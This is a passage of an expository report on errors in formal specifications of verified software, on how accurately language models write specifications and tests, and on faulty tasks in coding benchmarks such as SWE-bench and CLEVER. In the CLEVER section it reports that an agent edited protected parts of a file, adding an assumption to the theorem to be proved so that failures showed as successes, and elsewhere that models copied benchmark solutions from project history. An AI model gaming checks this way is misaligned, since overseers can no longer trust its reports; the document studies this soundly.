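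This uncovered two more errors. One was in the specification of DaisyNFS, a file server. The specification would have accepted a program that always answered certain requests with an error, a problem the DaisyNFS developers already knew about. The other was in a protocol for a group of computers that jointly perform one participant's duties on the Ethereum blockchain. Across all the specifications tested, 61 changed versions survived, and the researchers judged 13 of these to be false alarms. Running the tests took up to about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers. Understanding the results took people longer, an hour or two for the file server and up to several days for the largest systems.

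The developers of the six systems confirmed all ten errors. In the five that the automatic check found, the code appeared to be correct. AWS's programmers knew what encryption was for, so they wrote a method that encrypts, although the specification would have accepted one that didn't. Because their code worked, it hid the gap in the specification.

### Conditions that always pass

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous specifications early, through model checking, in which a tool explores every state a circuit design can reach and tests whether a formula always holds. The formula "every request gets a reply" passes vacuously if the design never produces a request. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who worked on this problem in the 1990s, reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, this always pointed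 to a real problem in the design, the formula or the assumptions about the design's surroundings. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb, and because it describes unfinished work, it probably overstates the share of vacuous formulas that remain in finished designs.

In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for errors in 169 proofs about a basic AWS library that other AWS software uses. They adapted all the proofs to one new verification tool and 153 of them to a second. The study took a year, including improving the first tool and checking the specifications. They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. In a simplified version of one faulty specification, a check runs only if a number *a* is both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5, so it never runs.

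As a safeguard, AWS used a report on which lines of code each proof had exercised, but this error went undetected, perhaps for several years. The report had no clear threshold for failure because some lines remain unexercised for good reasons. Priya and colleagues instead used vacuity detection, which looks for checks that no run of the program can reach. It also produced false alarms, partly because compilers duplicate some code and delete other code before the tool analyzes it.

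Another error came from a single wrong word. A buffer, which is a block of memory for storing text, should count as valid only if the memory exists or the buffer's capacity is zero. The specification used "length" instead of "capacity", so an empty buffer with a stated capacity of ten characters but no memory behind it counted as valid. When Priya and colleagues reported their findings, AWS reviewed its other proofs and fixed many similar errors.

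The vacuous condition in the financial contract that Goldweber and colleagues cite could have been much more expensive. The contract belonged to Notional Finance, a blockchain lending service. In January 2022 an outside researcher found that it valued some collateral at twice its worth. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, he showed on a private copy of the blockchain that he could withdraw all 26.2 million DAI from one of the service's markets. DAI is a currency designed to stay close to one US dollar.

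Notional Finance's *critical bug payout report* states that three audit firms had received the code containing the bug. Notional had also submitted the code for formal verification, which included a check designed to detect this flaw, but the check itself contained a mistake. Notional promised a $1 million bounty to the researcher who reported the bug. Unlike in most of the other cases, the program was wrong in the same place as the specification.

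### Failures outside the proof

Verified software can also fail in parts that the proof doesn't cover. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions, and a proof shows that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the code. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the results of testing 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. Fonseca and colleagues put the total at more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert.

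Two of CompCert's bugs came from a specification that was too weak. CompCert's formal description of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor does not have. The next tool in the chain rejected them. Other bugs were in CompCert's front end, which had not been proved correct. Yang's group found no errors in the proved optimisation steps, although they found optimisation errors in every other compiler they tested.

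*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes a similar result for lean-zip, a program for compressing files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that returns its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing, but lean-zip has further proofs about the individual steps. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told an AI agent to attack what was left. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs.

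They found two problems, both outside the proofs. One was in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own use. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps around to a very small number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but can write far more data than that. The blogger triggered this with a specially made 156-byte file, and every version of Lean up to then had the flaw. The other problem was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, and crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

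The attack found no memory errors in lean-zip's own compiled code. But its tools mainly detect crashes and misuse of memory, so the result is weak evidence about whether lean-zip's specifications are right.

### What verification achieves

The strongest argument for verification is that it removes whole classes of bug. Fonseca's eight-month search and Yang's compiler tests both support this, because the researchers looked hard for errors in the proved code and found none.

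*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 32 verified systems that people could download or already used. Four of the teams reported measurable savings after introducing verification, and others found subtle bugs that their normal testing had missed. For example, a doctoral student spent two weeks modelling and analysing the control software for a Dutch road tunnel and found that a rare combination of timing and events could make it get stuck, which unit tests and code review had not shown.

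The survey relies heavily on the developers' own papers and interviews, and developers usually report successes. Bertrand Meyer, one of its authors, created the Eiffel language, and an Eiffel library is one of the systems surveyed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards reporting successes. They also report that 22 of the 32 teams depended on some unverified element.

Defenders of verification also argue that a specification is short enough for people to check by hand, even when the program is not. This is true of some systems, such as Quark, a web browser with about a million lines of code and 142 lines stating its security properties. The argument is weaker for other systems, because the ratios of specification to code in the survey range from less than 0.03 to 100, though some teams probably counted proofs and intermediate conditions as specification, and readers do not have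 to trust those. Short specifications contain errors too. Independent reviewers of Ironclad Apps, a set of secure server programs with 3,546 lines of specification, found three errors in the description of how the processor divides up memory and two in the definition of a standard cryptographic function.

These reviewers did find the errors, and writing a specification formally can also expose false beliefs that nobody had questioned. *When Invariants Aren't* (2022), by Barry and Kirstein, describes a rule about the quantities in the program behind DAI. People had known of the rule since 2018 and thought they could prove it, but it was false. Kirstein works for Certora, the company that built Notional's faulty check.

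Engineers can also prove properties of the specification itself. CCA, an architecture from the processor designer Arm, is meant to hide a customer's data from whoever operates the computer, and it depends on a small piece of trusted software. *RealmEye* (2026) mentions a team that verified both the specification and a prototype of this software, using proofs, model checking and tests. Such work can find contradictions in a specification and violations of the security properties the team wrote down. But those properties are also a specification, so they can be wrong too.

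### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

The figures above have different units. Fonseca and colleagues report errors per group of systems, Beer's 20% is a share of formulas, and the Ironclad reviewers found at least five errors in 3,546 lines. To convert between them, we would need to know how many separate conditions each specification contains, but people can write the same requirement as one condition or ten.

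The number of errors is also uncertain, because auditors can count only the errors they find. Priya and colleagues write that they do not know which errors remain in the AWS proofs. Goldweber and colleagues were not experts in the systems they tested, so specialists might have found more. People also disagree about what counts as a specification error. IronFleet's developers rejected one of the two errors attributed to specifications, and Fonseca's total depends on whether false assumptions about the network and disk are part of the specification.

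Both audits also chose unusual systems. Fonseca's three were research prototypes. IronSpec's six were open-source projects in one language, and three came from a single company, Consensys. Together, the audits found at least one specification error in eight of the nine systems, or seven if IronFleet's developers are right. This suggests that errors are common in verified systems of this kind, but it cannot show what fraction of their conditions are wrong, or how often a wrong condition hides a bug that matters.

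## How accurate are the specifications and tests that language models write?

The audits of verified systems could not produce an error rate, because nobody can count the separate conditions in a large specification. Researchers who study language models avoid this problem by giving a model hundreds of small tasks, asking for one specification for each, and counting the tasks it gets wrong. In studies from 2026, the best models wrote fully correct specifications for between about a fifth and over nine-tenths of the tasks. Much of that spread comes from how hard the tasks were and how strictly the researchers checked the answers.

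### Two ways to fail

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use a function that returns the largest number in a list to explain how specifications are scored. One faulty postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every item. For [5, 2, 10] it accepts 20, which isn't in the list, so it is too weak. Another has the right conditions but adds that the result can't be negative. It rejects −2 as the answer for [−5, −2, −10], so it is too strong. Scoring a specification therefore requires outputs known to be right, which it should accept, and outputs known to be wrong, which it should reject.

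Papers often call these two properties "sound" and "complete", but differ on which is which. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification complete if it accepts everything correct. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, call a set of postconditions complete if it also rejects faulty programs. The "completeness" figures in the two papers therefore measure different things.

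| What the specification does | Agarwal and colleagues | Zhang and Zhai | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right outputs | Complete | Correct | Too strong |
| Rejects wrong outputs | Sound | Complete (if also correct) | Too weak |

A precondition that is too weak makes the contract as a whole too strong. If a model leaves out a precondition, for example, the contract requires correct results even for inputs the program was never meant to handle, so a correct program may fail its proof.

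Right outputs are easy to collect by running any correct program. To get wrong outputs, researchers usually make small changes to a correct program and keep the faulty variants. If the variants are too crude, even a weak specification will reject all their wrong outputs and look better than it is.

### The first studies

This line of research began in 2024 with nl2postcond, a study by Madeline Endres, Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues. They gave models such as GPT-4 descriptions of Python functions from HumanEval, a public set of short programming problems, and asked for a postcondition for each. They also tested whether the postconditions rejected faulty variants of the functions. According to Prasetya and colleagues, the models failed to produce a correct postcondition for about 39% of the programs, though asking for a single assertion may have made the task harder than necessary. The generated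 postconditions still caught 64 historical bugs from real Java projects.

Another 2024 study, by He and colleagues, used much smaller models and reported that 99% of the generated postconditions were valid. But the researchers asked only for partial conditions, such as that the result is not null or lies within a certain range. Such conditions are easy to get right because they rule out so little, though human programmers mostly write this kind too.

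Prasetya and colleagues asked language models to write full preconditions and postconditions. The researchers worried that the models had seen HumanEval in training, so they wrote 40 new tasks by changing old ones. For example, one original task was to return the numbers that contain no even digit, in order. The new version is to return the numbers with a digit divisible by some *k*, where 0 always counts as divisible. The researchers gave each task to 24 models ten times. No model formalised every task correctly, though the commercial models were often close. The commercial models' specifications leaned slightly towards rejecting correct outputs, while open models more often produced code that didn't work at all. All the models did better on preconditions, most of which were very simple in this set.

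The newest commercial model in that study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but the finding about tests is less dated. The researchers wrote 765 tests by hand, which exercised every branch of the reference programs. When they added about 3,000 tests from automatic tools, some conditions that had passed the handwritten tests turned out to be wrong.

### Competition problems

Agarwal and colleagues had better tests because they used data from Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, rivals can try to break it with an input of their own. The site records whether the input was valid and whether the program answered correctly. These attempts gave the researchers an average of 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs per problem, many of them from subtle mistakes that people had made.

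The Verus-SpecBench benchmark has 581 Codeforces problems. The model must translate each problem statement into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a proof tool for the programming language Rust. It can test its draft on three sample cases and has 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per problem. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right verdict on every hidden test.

| Model | Accepted everything right | Also rejected everything wrong |
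|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

The open models often failed because their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 245 wrong specifications, but 109 of them accepted every valid input and correct output, so a researcher who tested only with correct examples would have missed the errors. The same was true of about 27 of Gemini's 129 wrong specifications.

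In one problem, the program must find pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In another, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimise a certain ratio. The model wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles' ratios but never used it in the postcondition, so any rectangle passed. In a third problem, all but one of the given rectangles are guaranteed to share a common point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left out this guarantee, which made it impossible to prove a correct solution correct.

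Gemini made the opposite mistake on a problem about counting points inside circles, writing a postcondition so elaborate that it rejected correct answers. Claude succeeded with a simpler description of the same condition.

A model can write a wrong specification for a problem it understands well enough to solve. The researchers checked 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had only one right output. The same model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them (82%). The comparison is partly unfair, because models have seen far more Python than Verus. But unfamiliar notation doesn't explain the missing ratio in the stick problem, since the model had already written the formula.

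The errors also varied from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.3-Codex solved between 55.9% and 57.8% of the problems in each of three runs over the whole benchmark. It solved 75.6% at least once but only 34.8% all three times. These figures would be much closer together if it had failed on the same problems every time.

A developer might ask a model to review the specifications before using them. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. It approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 right ones. Reviewing therefore reduced the share of wrong specifications from 36% of those that compiled to about 14% of those it approved. A different model might have judged better, but the researchers did not try one.

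The benchmark probably overestimates the models' accuracy for two reasons. Its tests are finite, so some specifications that passed may still be wrong. Contest authors also write unusually precise problem statements that spell out the limits on every input.

### Code from real projects

Zhang and Zhai tested models on code closer to ordinary programming, using 420 methods from 121 open-source Java and Python projects. They gave models a method's code, its description in the comments, or both, and asked for postconditions. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original method never violated it while the project's tests ran. A correct set also counted as complete if it caught every faulty variant of the method (about 24 per method).

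GPT-5's postconditions were correct for 48.3% of the tasks and complete for 25.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct more often (62.9%) but complete less often (20.7%), so about two-thirds of its correct answers let at least one faulty variant through. With five attempts, GPT-5 produced at least one complete answer for 44.6% of the tasks. Completeness is a demanding standard, because missing one variant out of 24 counts as failure, but the researchers had first confirmed that a complete set of postconditions existed for every method.

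The researchers examined 50 incorrect sets by hand. In 54% of them, the model had misused the contract notation. For example, several Java sets applied the "old" keyword to a variable that did not exist before the method ran. Another 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor the comments supported. When they added a short guide to the notation to the prompt, Claude's share of correct answers rose to 81.4%, but its share of complete answers reached only 28.3%.

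Familiarity with the notation therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. In a separate sample of 50 faulty variants that correct postconditions had missed, 78% changed the method's return value in a way that the postcondition didn't restrict, and another 16% changed the state of an object that the postcondition ignored. The models had often checked only the result's type, its rough range or a few special cases. In a third of the sample the return value was a number or something equally simple, so complicated data doesn't explain those misses.

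The models did worse on methods that depended on other code in the same project. Averaged over models and settings, they produced complete postconditions for 3.5% of such methods in Python and 9.0% of those that needed only the standard library. In Java, the figures were 18.8% and 31.6%. Most commercial code depends on other code in its project, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

### Specifications written for a proof

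Besides a contract, proof tools often need invariants for each loop and hints about how the data are arranged in memory. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, gave models 303 C functions with the intended behaviour already stated, in prose or in logic, and asked them to write whatever else the proof needed. VeriFast, the proof tool, verified only 31.4% of the results.

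The low success rate is not alarming in itself, because a missing hint makes the proof fail and the programmer finds out. In a sample of failed functions, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this type of tool. Changes to the code or contracts are more worrying, because a proof can still succeed against a weakened contract. The models preserved the intended behaviour of the code in 91% of cases and that of the contracts in 92%, so they altered one or the other in up to about a sixth of cases.

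Prasetya and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Faria and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to add contracts and loop invariants to existing Dafny programs. Returning the proof tool's error messages to the model greatly raised the success rate. But the tool checks only whether the program and specification agree, so if the model writes a contract that describes a program's buggy behaviour, the proof succeeds.

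### The CLEVER audit

All these scores are valid only if the researchers' own standard of correctness is right. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked this for CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems adapted from HumanEval. People had written a reference specification for each problem in Lean. To score on CLEVER, a model must write its own specification, prove that it is equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the models completed all four steps for one of the 161 problems.

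The auditors gave the benchmark to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether one was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the description, and justify its answer. The auditors merged the verdicts from Claude's runs and inspected them by hand.

The auditors judged 80 of the 161 human-written references to be wrong. In 13 other cases, the reference was sound but the description also allowed a different reading, and no agent's specification counted as equivalent to the reference in Claude's merged results. Four entries were impossible for other reasons, two of them because they required solving open problems in mathematics, such as the Collatz conjecture. The auditors sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted all of them and are correcting the benchmark.

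In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the cause was a mistake in using Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, if a function should return the largest item of a non-empty list, the specification "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item" is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can meet it. In other references, a missing pair of brackets changed what a condition applied to, or subtraction stopped at zero because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values. The most common error of meaning, in 21 references, was misreading the description or formalising something else.

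Most of the disputed readings involved unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or a negative number where the description seemed to expect a positive one. One CLEVER problem asks for dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether a single-digit month is allowed. The person writing the reference has to choose one reading, and a model that chooses the other fails.

The agents' own specifications look much better than the references, but the evidence for them is of a different kind:

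| Agent's model | Judged valid, first run | Judged valid in at least one run | Proved equivalent to the reference in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 28.6% |

The agents judged which of their own specifications were valid. CLEVER's developers confirmed the faults in the references, but that doesn't show the agents' versions were right. The auditors looked through Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable. They also report that Claude's later attempts to write programs sometimes exposed faults in its specifications that the earlier comparison had missed.

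The 98.8% is also the best of three runs. One run used guidelines drawn from Claude's first attempt at the same problems, and another let Claude submit up to four specifications per problem. The 91.3% from the first run is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get by asking once. If Claude missed a quarter of its own errors, as GPT-5.3-Codex did on the competition problems, the 91.3% would fall only to about 89%.

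For the 80 problems whose references survived the audit, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference in 65 cases (81%) and judged it valid in 78 (97.5%). The 81% is a firmer lower bound on accuracy. Some of the 13 specifications that Claude judged valid but did not prove equivalent are probably legitimate alternative readings of the problem, so the true figure should lie between 81% and 97.5%.

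The same Claude model scored only 51.1% on Verus-SpecBench. CLEVER's HumanEval problems are easier and have been public since 2021, and the two benchmarks use different notations. The scoring also differs, since Verus-SpecBench includes hidden tests from human attackers, whereas the CLEVER figure relies on the agents' judgement. Nobody has scored the same specifications both ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the problems and how much from the scoring.

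The evidence that the references are faulty is stronger. Claude's runs found 81 flawed entries, 80 with a faulty specification and one with a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts the auditors did not use in the merged result, also judged the reference faulty in 77 of these. An earlier check that used automatic tests had flagged only 18 entries. Claude's attempts to prove programs correct against the references exposed only 44 of the 81 flawed entries. For 34 others, it wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed reference.

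Another reason to be careful with agents' reports of their own success is that, in early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it had been told to leave alone. For example, it added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, until the auditors added a check that restored the original text.

### Tests that models write

Developers ask models for tests far more often than for formal specifications. A model can take a test's expected result from the task description or from the code being tested. If the code is wrong and the model follows it, the test will pass with the bug and fail once the bug is fixed. For example, a model shown the Eiffel method that inserted "un" into "fold" and produced "funold" might record "funold" as the expected result.

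Michael Konstantinou and colleagues reported in 2024 that assertions written by language models for Java code tended to capture what the code did, even where it was supposed to do something else. That year, Dong Huang and colleagues compared the tests that 11 models wrote for correct and incorrect versions of the same programs. Tests written from correct code were 57% more accurate and detected 24% more bugs. In code from real projects, showing the model a faulty version made its tests 47% worse at detecting bugs.

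Some testing tools make the problem worse by design. Noble Saji Mathews and Meiyappan Nagappan pointed out in 2024 that these tools discard any generated test that fails on the current code. Such a tool would delete a test that correctly expects "unfold", because it fails, and keep the one that expects "funold".

The postcondition studies have a related problem. Zhang and Zhai assume that each project's existing method is correct. If the method has a bug that the project's tests miss, their evaluation accepts a model's postcondition when it describes the buggy behavior and rejects it when it describes what the programmer wanted.

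Models have also struggled to find inputs that expose wrong programs. Shiven Sinha and colleagues (2025) collected incorrect contest programs that people had managed to break, and asked models to find an input on which each one fails. OpenAI's o3-mini did best but succeeded for fewer than 9%, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems itself. These programs were nearly correct, so 9% is not an estimate for ordinary bugs. Agarwal and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use human attacks instead of asking a model to invent hard cases. These studies all used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better. But the problem of copying the code's behaviour doesn't depend only on ability, because code doesn't mark which parts of its behaviour are intended.

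### Do models err where people err?

On CLEVER, the human authors mostly made notation errors, while Claude's rare errors were almost all errors of meaning, usually a missing constraint. This difference reflects familiarity with Lean more than a general difference between models and people, since models working in less familiar notations, such as VeriFast's, also made mostly notation errors.

Programmers and language models both tend to leave things out of specifications. Programmers write null checks and leave the result unspecified, AT&T's developers blamed missing information more often than ambiguity, and the models in Zhang and Zhai's study checked a result's type and range but not its value. A weak specification is shorter, and it passes every test that uses only correct examples, so neither a person nor a model gets any signal that something is missing. Models also write specifications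 that are too strict. Most of Gemini's wrong specifications on Verus-SpecBench failed to accept something correct, and a third of the incorrect postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined demanded behaviour that nobody had asked for.

People and models seem to leave out facts for different reasons. People omit facts that are too familiar to mention. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted facts printed in the problem statement, and would often have included them on another attempt. Random errors like these are easier to deal with, because a developer can ask several times and compare the answers. Some errors are shared by several models, and these are harder to catch. On three of CLEVER's flawed entries, GPT-5.4 or Kimi reproduced the mistake in the human reference and so passed the equivalence test.

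None of these benchmarks tests the hardest part of a person's job when writing a specification, which is finding out what somebody wants. Every task came with working code or a written description, and in most cases the description was good. The error rates therefore apply only to translating a clear description into a formal one. When the description leaves something out, as it did with the date format, a model can notice the gap and ask, but on CLEVER it had nobody to ask and had to guess.

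## How many coding tasks used to test AI models have faulty tests or descriptions?

People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and about half were wrong. People also wrote most of the checkers that developers use to compare coding models, which are usually tests by a software project's own programmers. The best-studied sets of tasks are SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, and two later sets, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Reviewers discarded about two-thirds of the original SWE-bench tasks they examined. The later sets were meant to avoid the same problems, but by the best estimates roughly a quarter to a third of their tasks are still faulty.

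### From a bug report to a grade

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, that included new tests. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before those changes, but not the new tests, and has to produce its own changes, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the new tests and doesn't break any that passed before.

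Each task therefore has two specifications, the issue and the tests. The person who reported the bug wanted help, and the developer who wrote the tests wanted to confirm one particular fix. The benchmark's makers checked only that the old code fails the tests and the developer's fix passes them, so the tests could still reject every other correct fix or accept many wrong ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its options and asked whether he was missing something. The test requires the function to warn, in one exact wording, that the option will be removed. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see. A programmer who made the option work would fail the test.

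### What human reviewers removed

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could program on their own, but it suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. It had 93 developers review 1,699 of them. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% in total.

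The rule exaggerates these shares. If each reviewer independently flagged one sound task in ten by mistake, about 27% of the sound tasks would get at least one flag from the three reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably filtered out too many tasks, because it wanted a clean set more than an accurate count.

OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, noted that the selection favored clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, which made the set a somewhat biased sample of real programming.

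### The problems that models kept failing

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found faults in at least 59.4% of them. Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that enforced details of one particular solution, 18.8% had tests that checked behaviour missing from the description, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

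The 59.4% applies to a sample of problems that models failed, not to all of Verified. Tests that reject correct fixes cause models to fail, so they make up a far larger share of that sample than of the full set. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for all 500 would be about 16%.

The true rate is higher, because models sometimes pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option, edit_only, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task was about.

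Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the rate for the whole set by asking one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests. They flagged a task if both models answered no. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those that were fine. It flagged 23% of Verified. Correcting for the method's known errors barely changes this figure, but the researchers measured those errors on clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

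Flagged tasks made up 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents solved.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the new tests of flagged tasks. A model loosened the test requirements that the issue had left open, and 61% of the patches passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and only 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, but it doesn't prove that the 61% were correct. A patch might be wrong in the part the looser test no longer checks, and the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

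### Four kinds of fault

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, with requirements added to fill gaps in the issues. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July the company withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges rated all 731 tasks and flagged 35% for strict tests alone,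 but the researchers had no Pro tasks known to be fine, so they could not measure false alarms.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. One is tests that are too strong because they require a name or design that the description doesn't mention. For example, one Verified task is to add data types to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import get_annotation, a function the developer happened to create. If a patch draws the right diagrams without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

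Descriptions can also omit behaviour that the tests check. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with a function, but the task's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. These tests are also too strong, given what the model was told. Adding the missing issues to the description or removing their tests would repair the task.

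Tests are too weak when they miss required behaviour. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developer's fix first converts the password to text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

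The remaining category is misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a Pro task whose description specified one space where the test required two. As a check on that description, the test is both too strong and too weak, because it rejects a patch that follows the description and accepts one that uses two spaces. The project may have wanted two spaces, in which case the test is right and the description is wrong.

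A pull request can itself be faulty. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports that the pull request did not match the issue in 68 of Verified's 500 tasks. In 30 of these, the developer's fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, and the project had to correct it later.

If 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all its tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are probably due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped Pro in June because some models copied the correct solution from the project's history.

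### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's February review started from failures, so it could not measure how often tests accept wrong patches. Other researchers have examined patches that passed. An early study, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), looked at 251 that had passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench. Some changed files unrelated to the real fix, and others handled only part of the problem.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a model to write tests that would distinguish each patch from the developer's fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Because a different patch isn't necessarily wrong, they inspected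 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

In one case, SymPy gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting switched off. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

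Yu and colleagues went further by strengthening the tests themselves. They aimed new tests at code that the old ones had never run, and at wrong patches that a model had designed to get past the existing tests. The score of the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. They also ran the tests from an earlier strengthening tool on the same patches:

| Method | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
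|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: run all of the project's tests | From three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: compare with the developer's fix, inspect a sample | From three agents | About 11% (estimate) |
| Earlier tool: add tests written by a model | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues: add tests aimed at gaps and invented errors | The same 11,041 | 19.8% |

The rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 20 on identical patches, so the measured rate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check. More thorough checking can also introduce errors. Yu and colleagues inspected their own tests by hand, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, and corrected them.

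Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. Their summary of the Django issue doesn't indicate that a password could be something other than text, so someone applying Aggarwal and Hu's standard might consider the new test unfair. A patch can also pass every test even though the project's maintainers would reject it.

Weak tests seem to affect more tasks than overly strict ones. In 251 of Verified's 500 tasks (50.2%), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the strengthened ones, while Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% as too strict. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result fits the pattern in contracts, where programmers' errors are mostly missing conditions. Reviewers who read tests may underestimate how many are weak. In the July review of Pro, OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the most common fault for only 9.4% of tasks, and its agents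 for 4.1%.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

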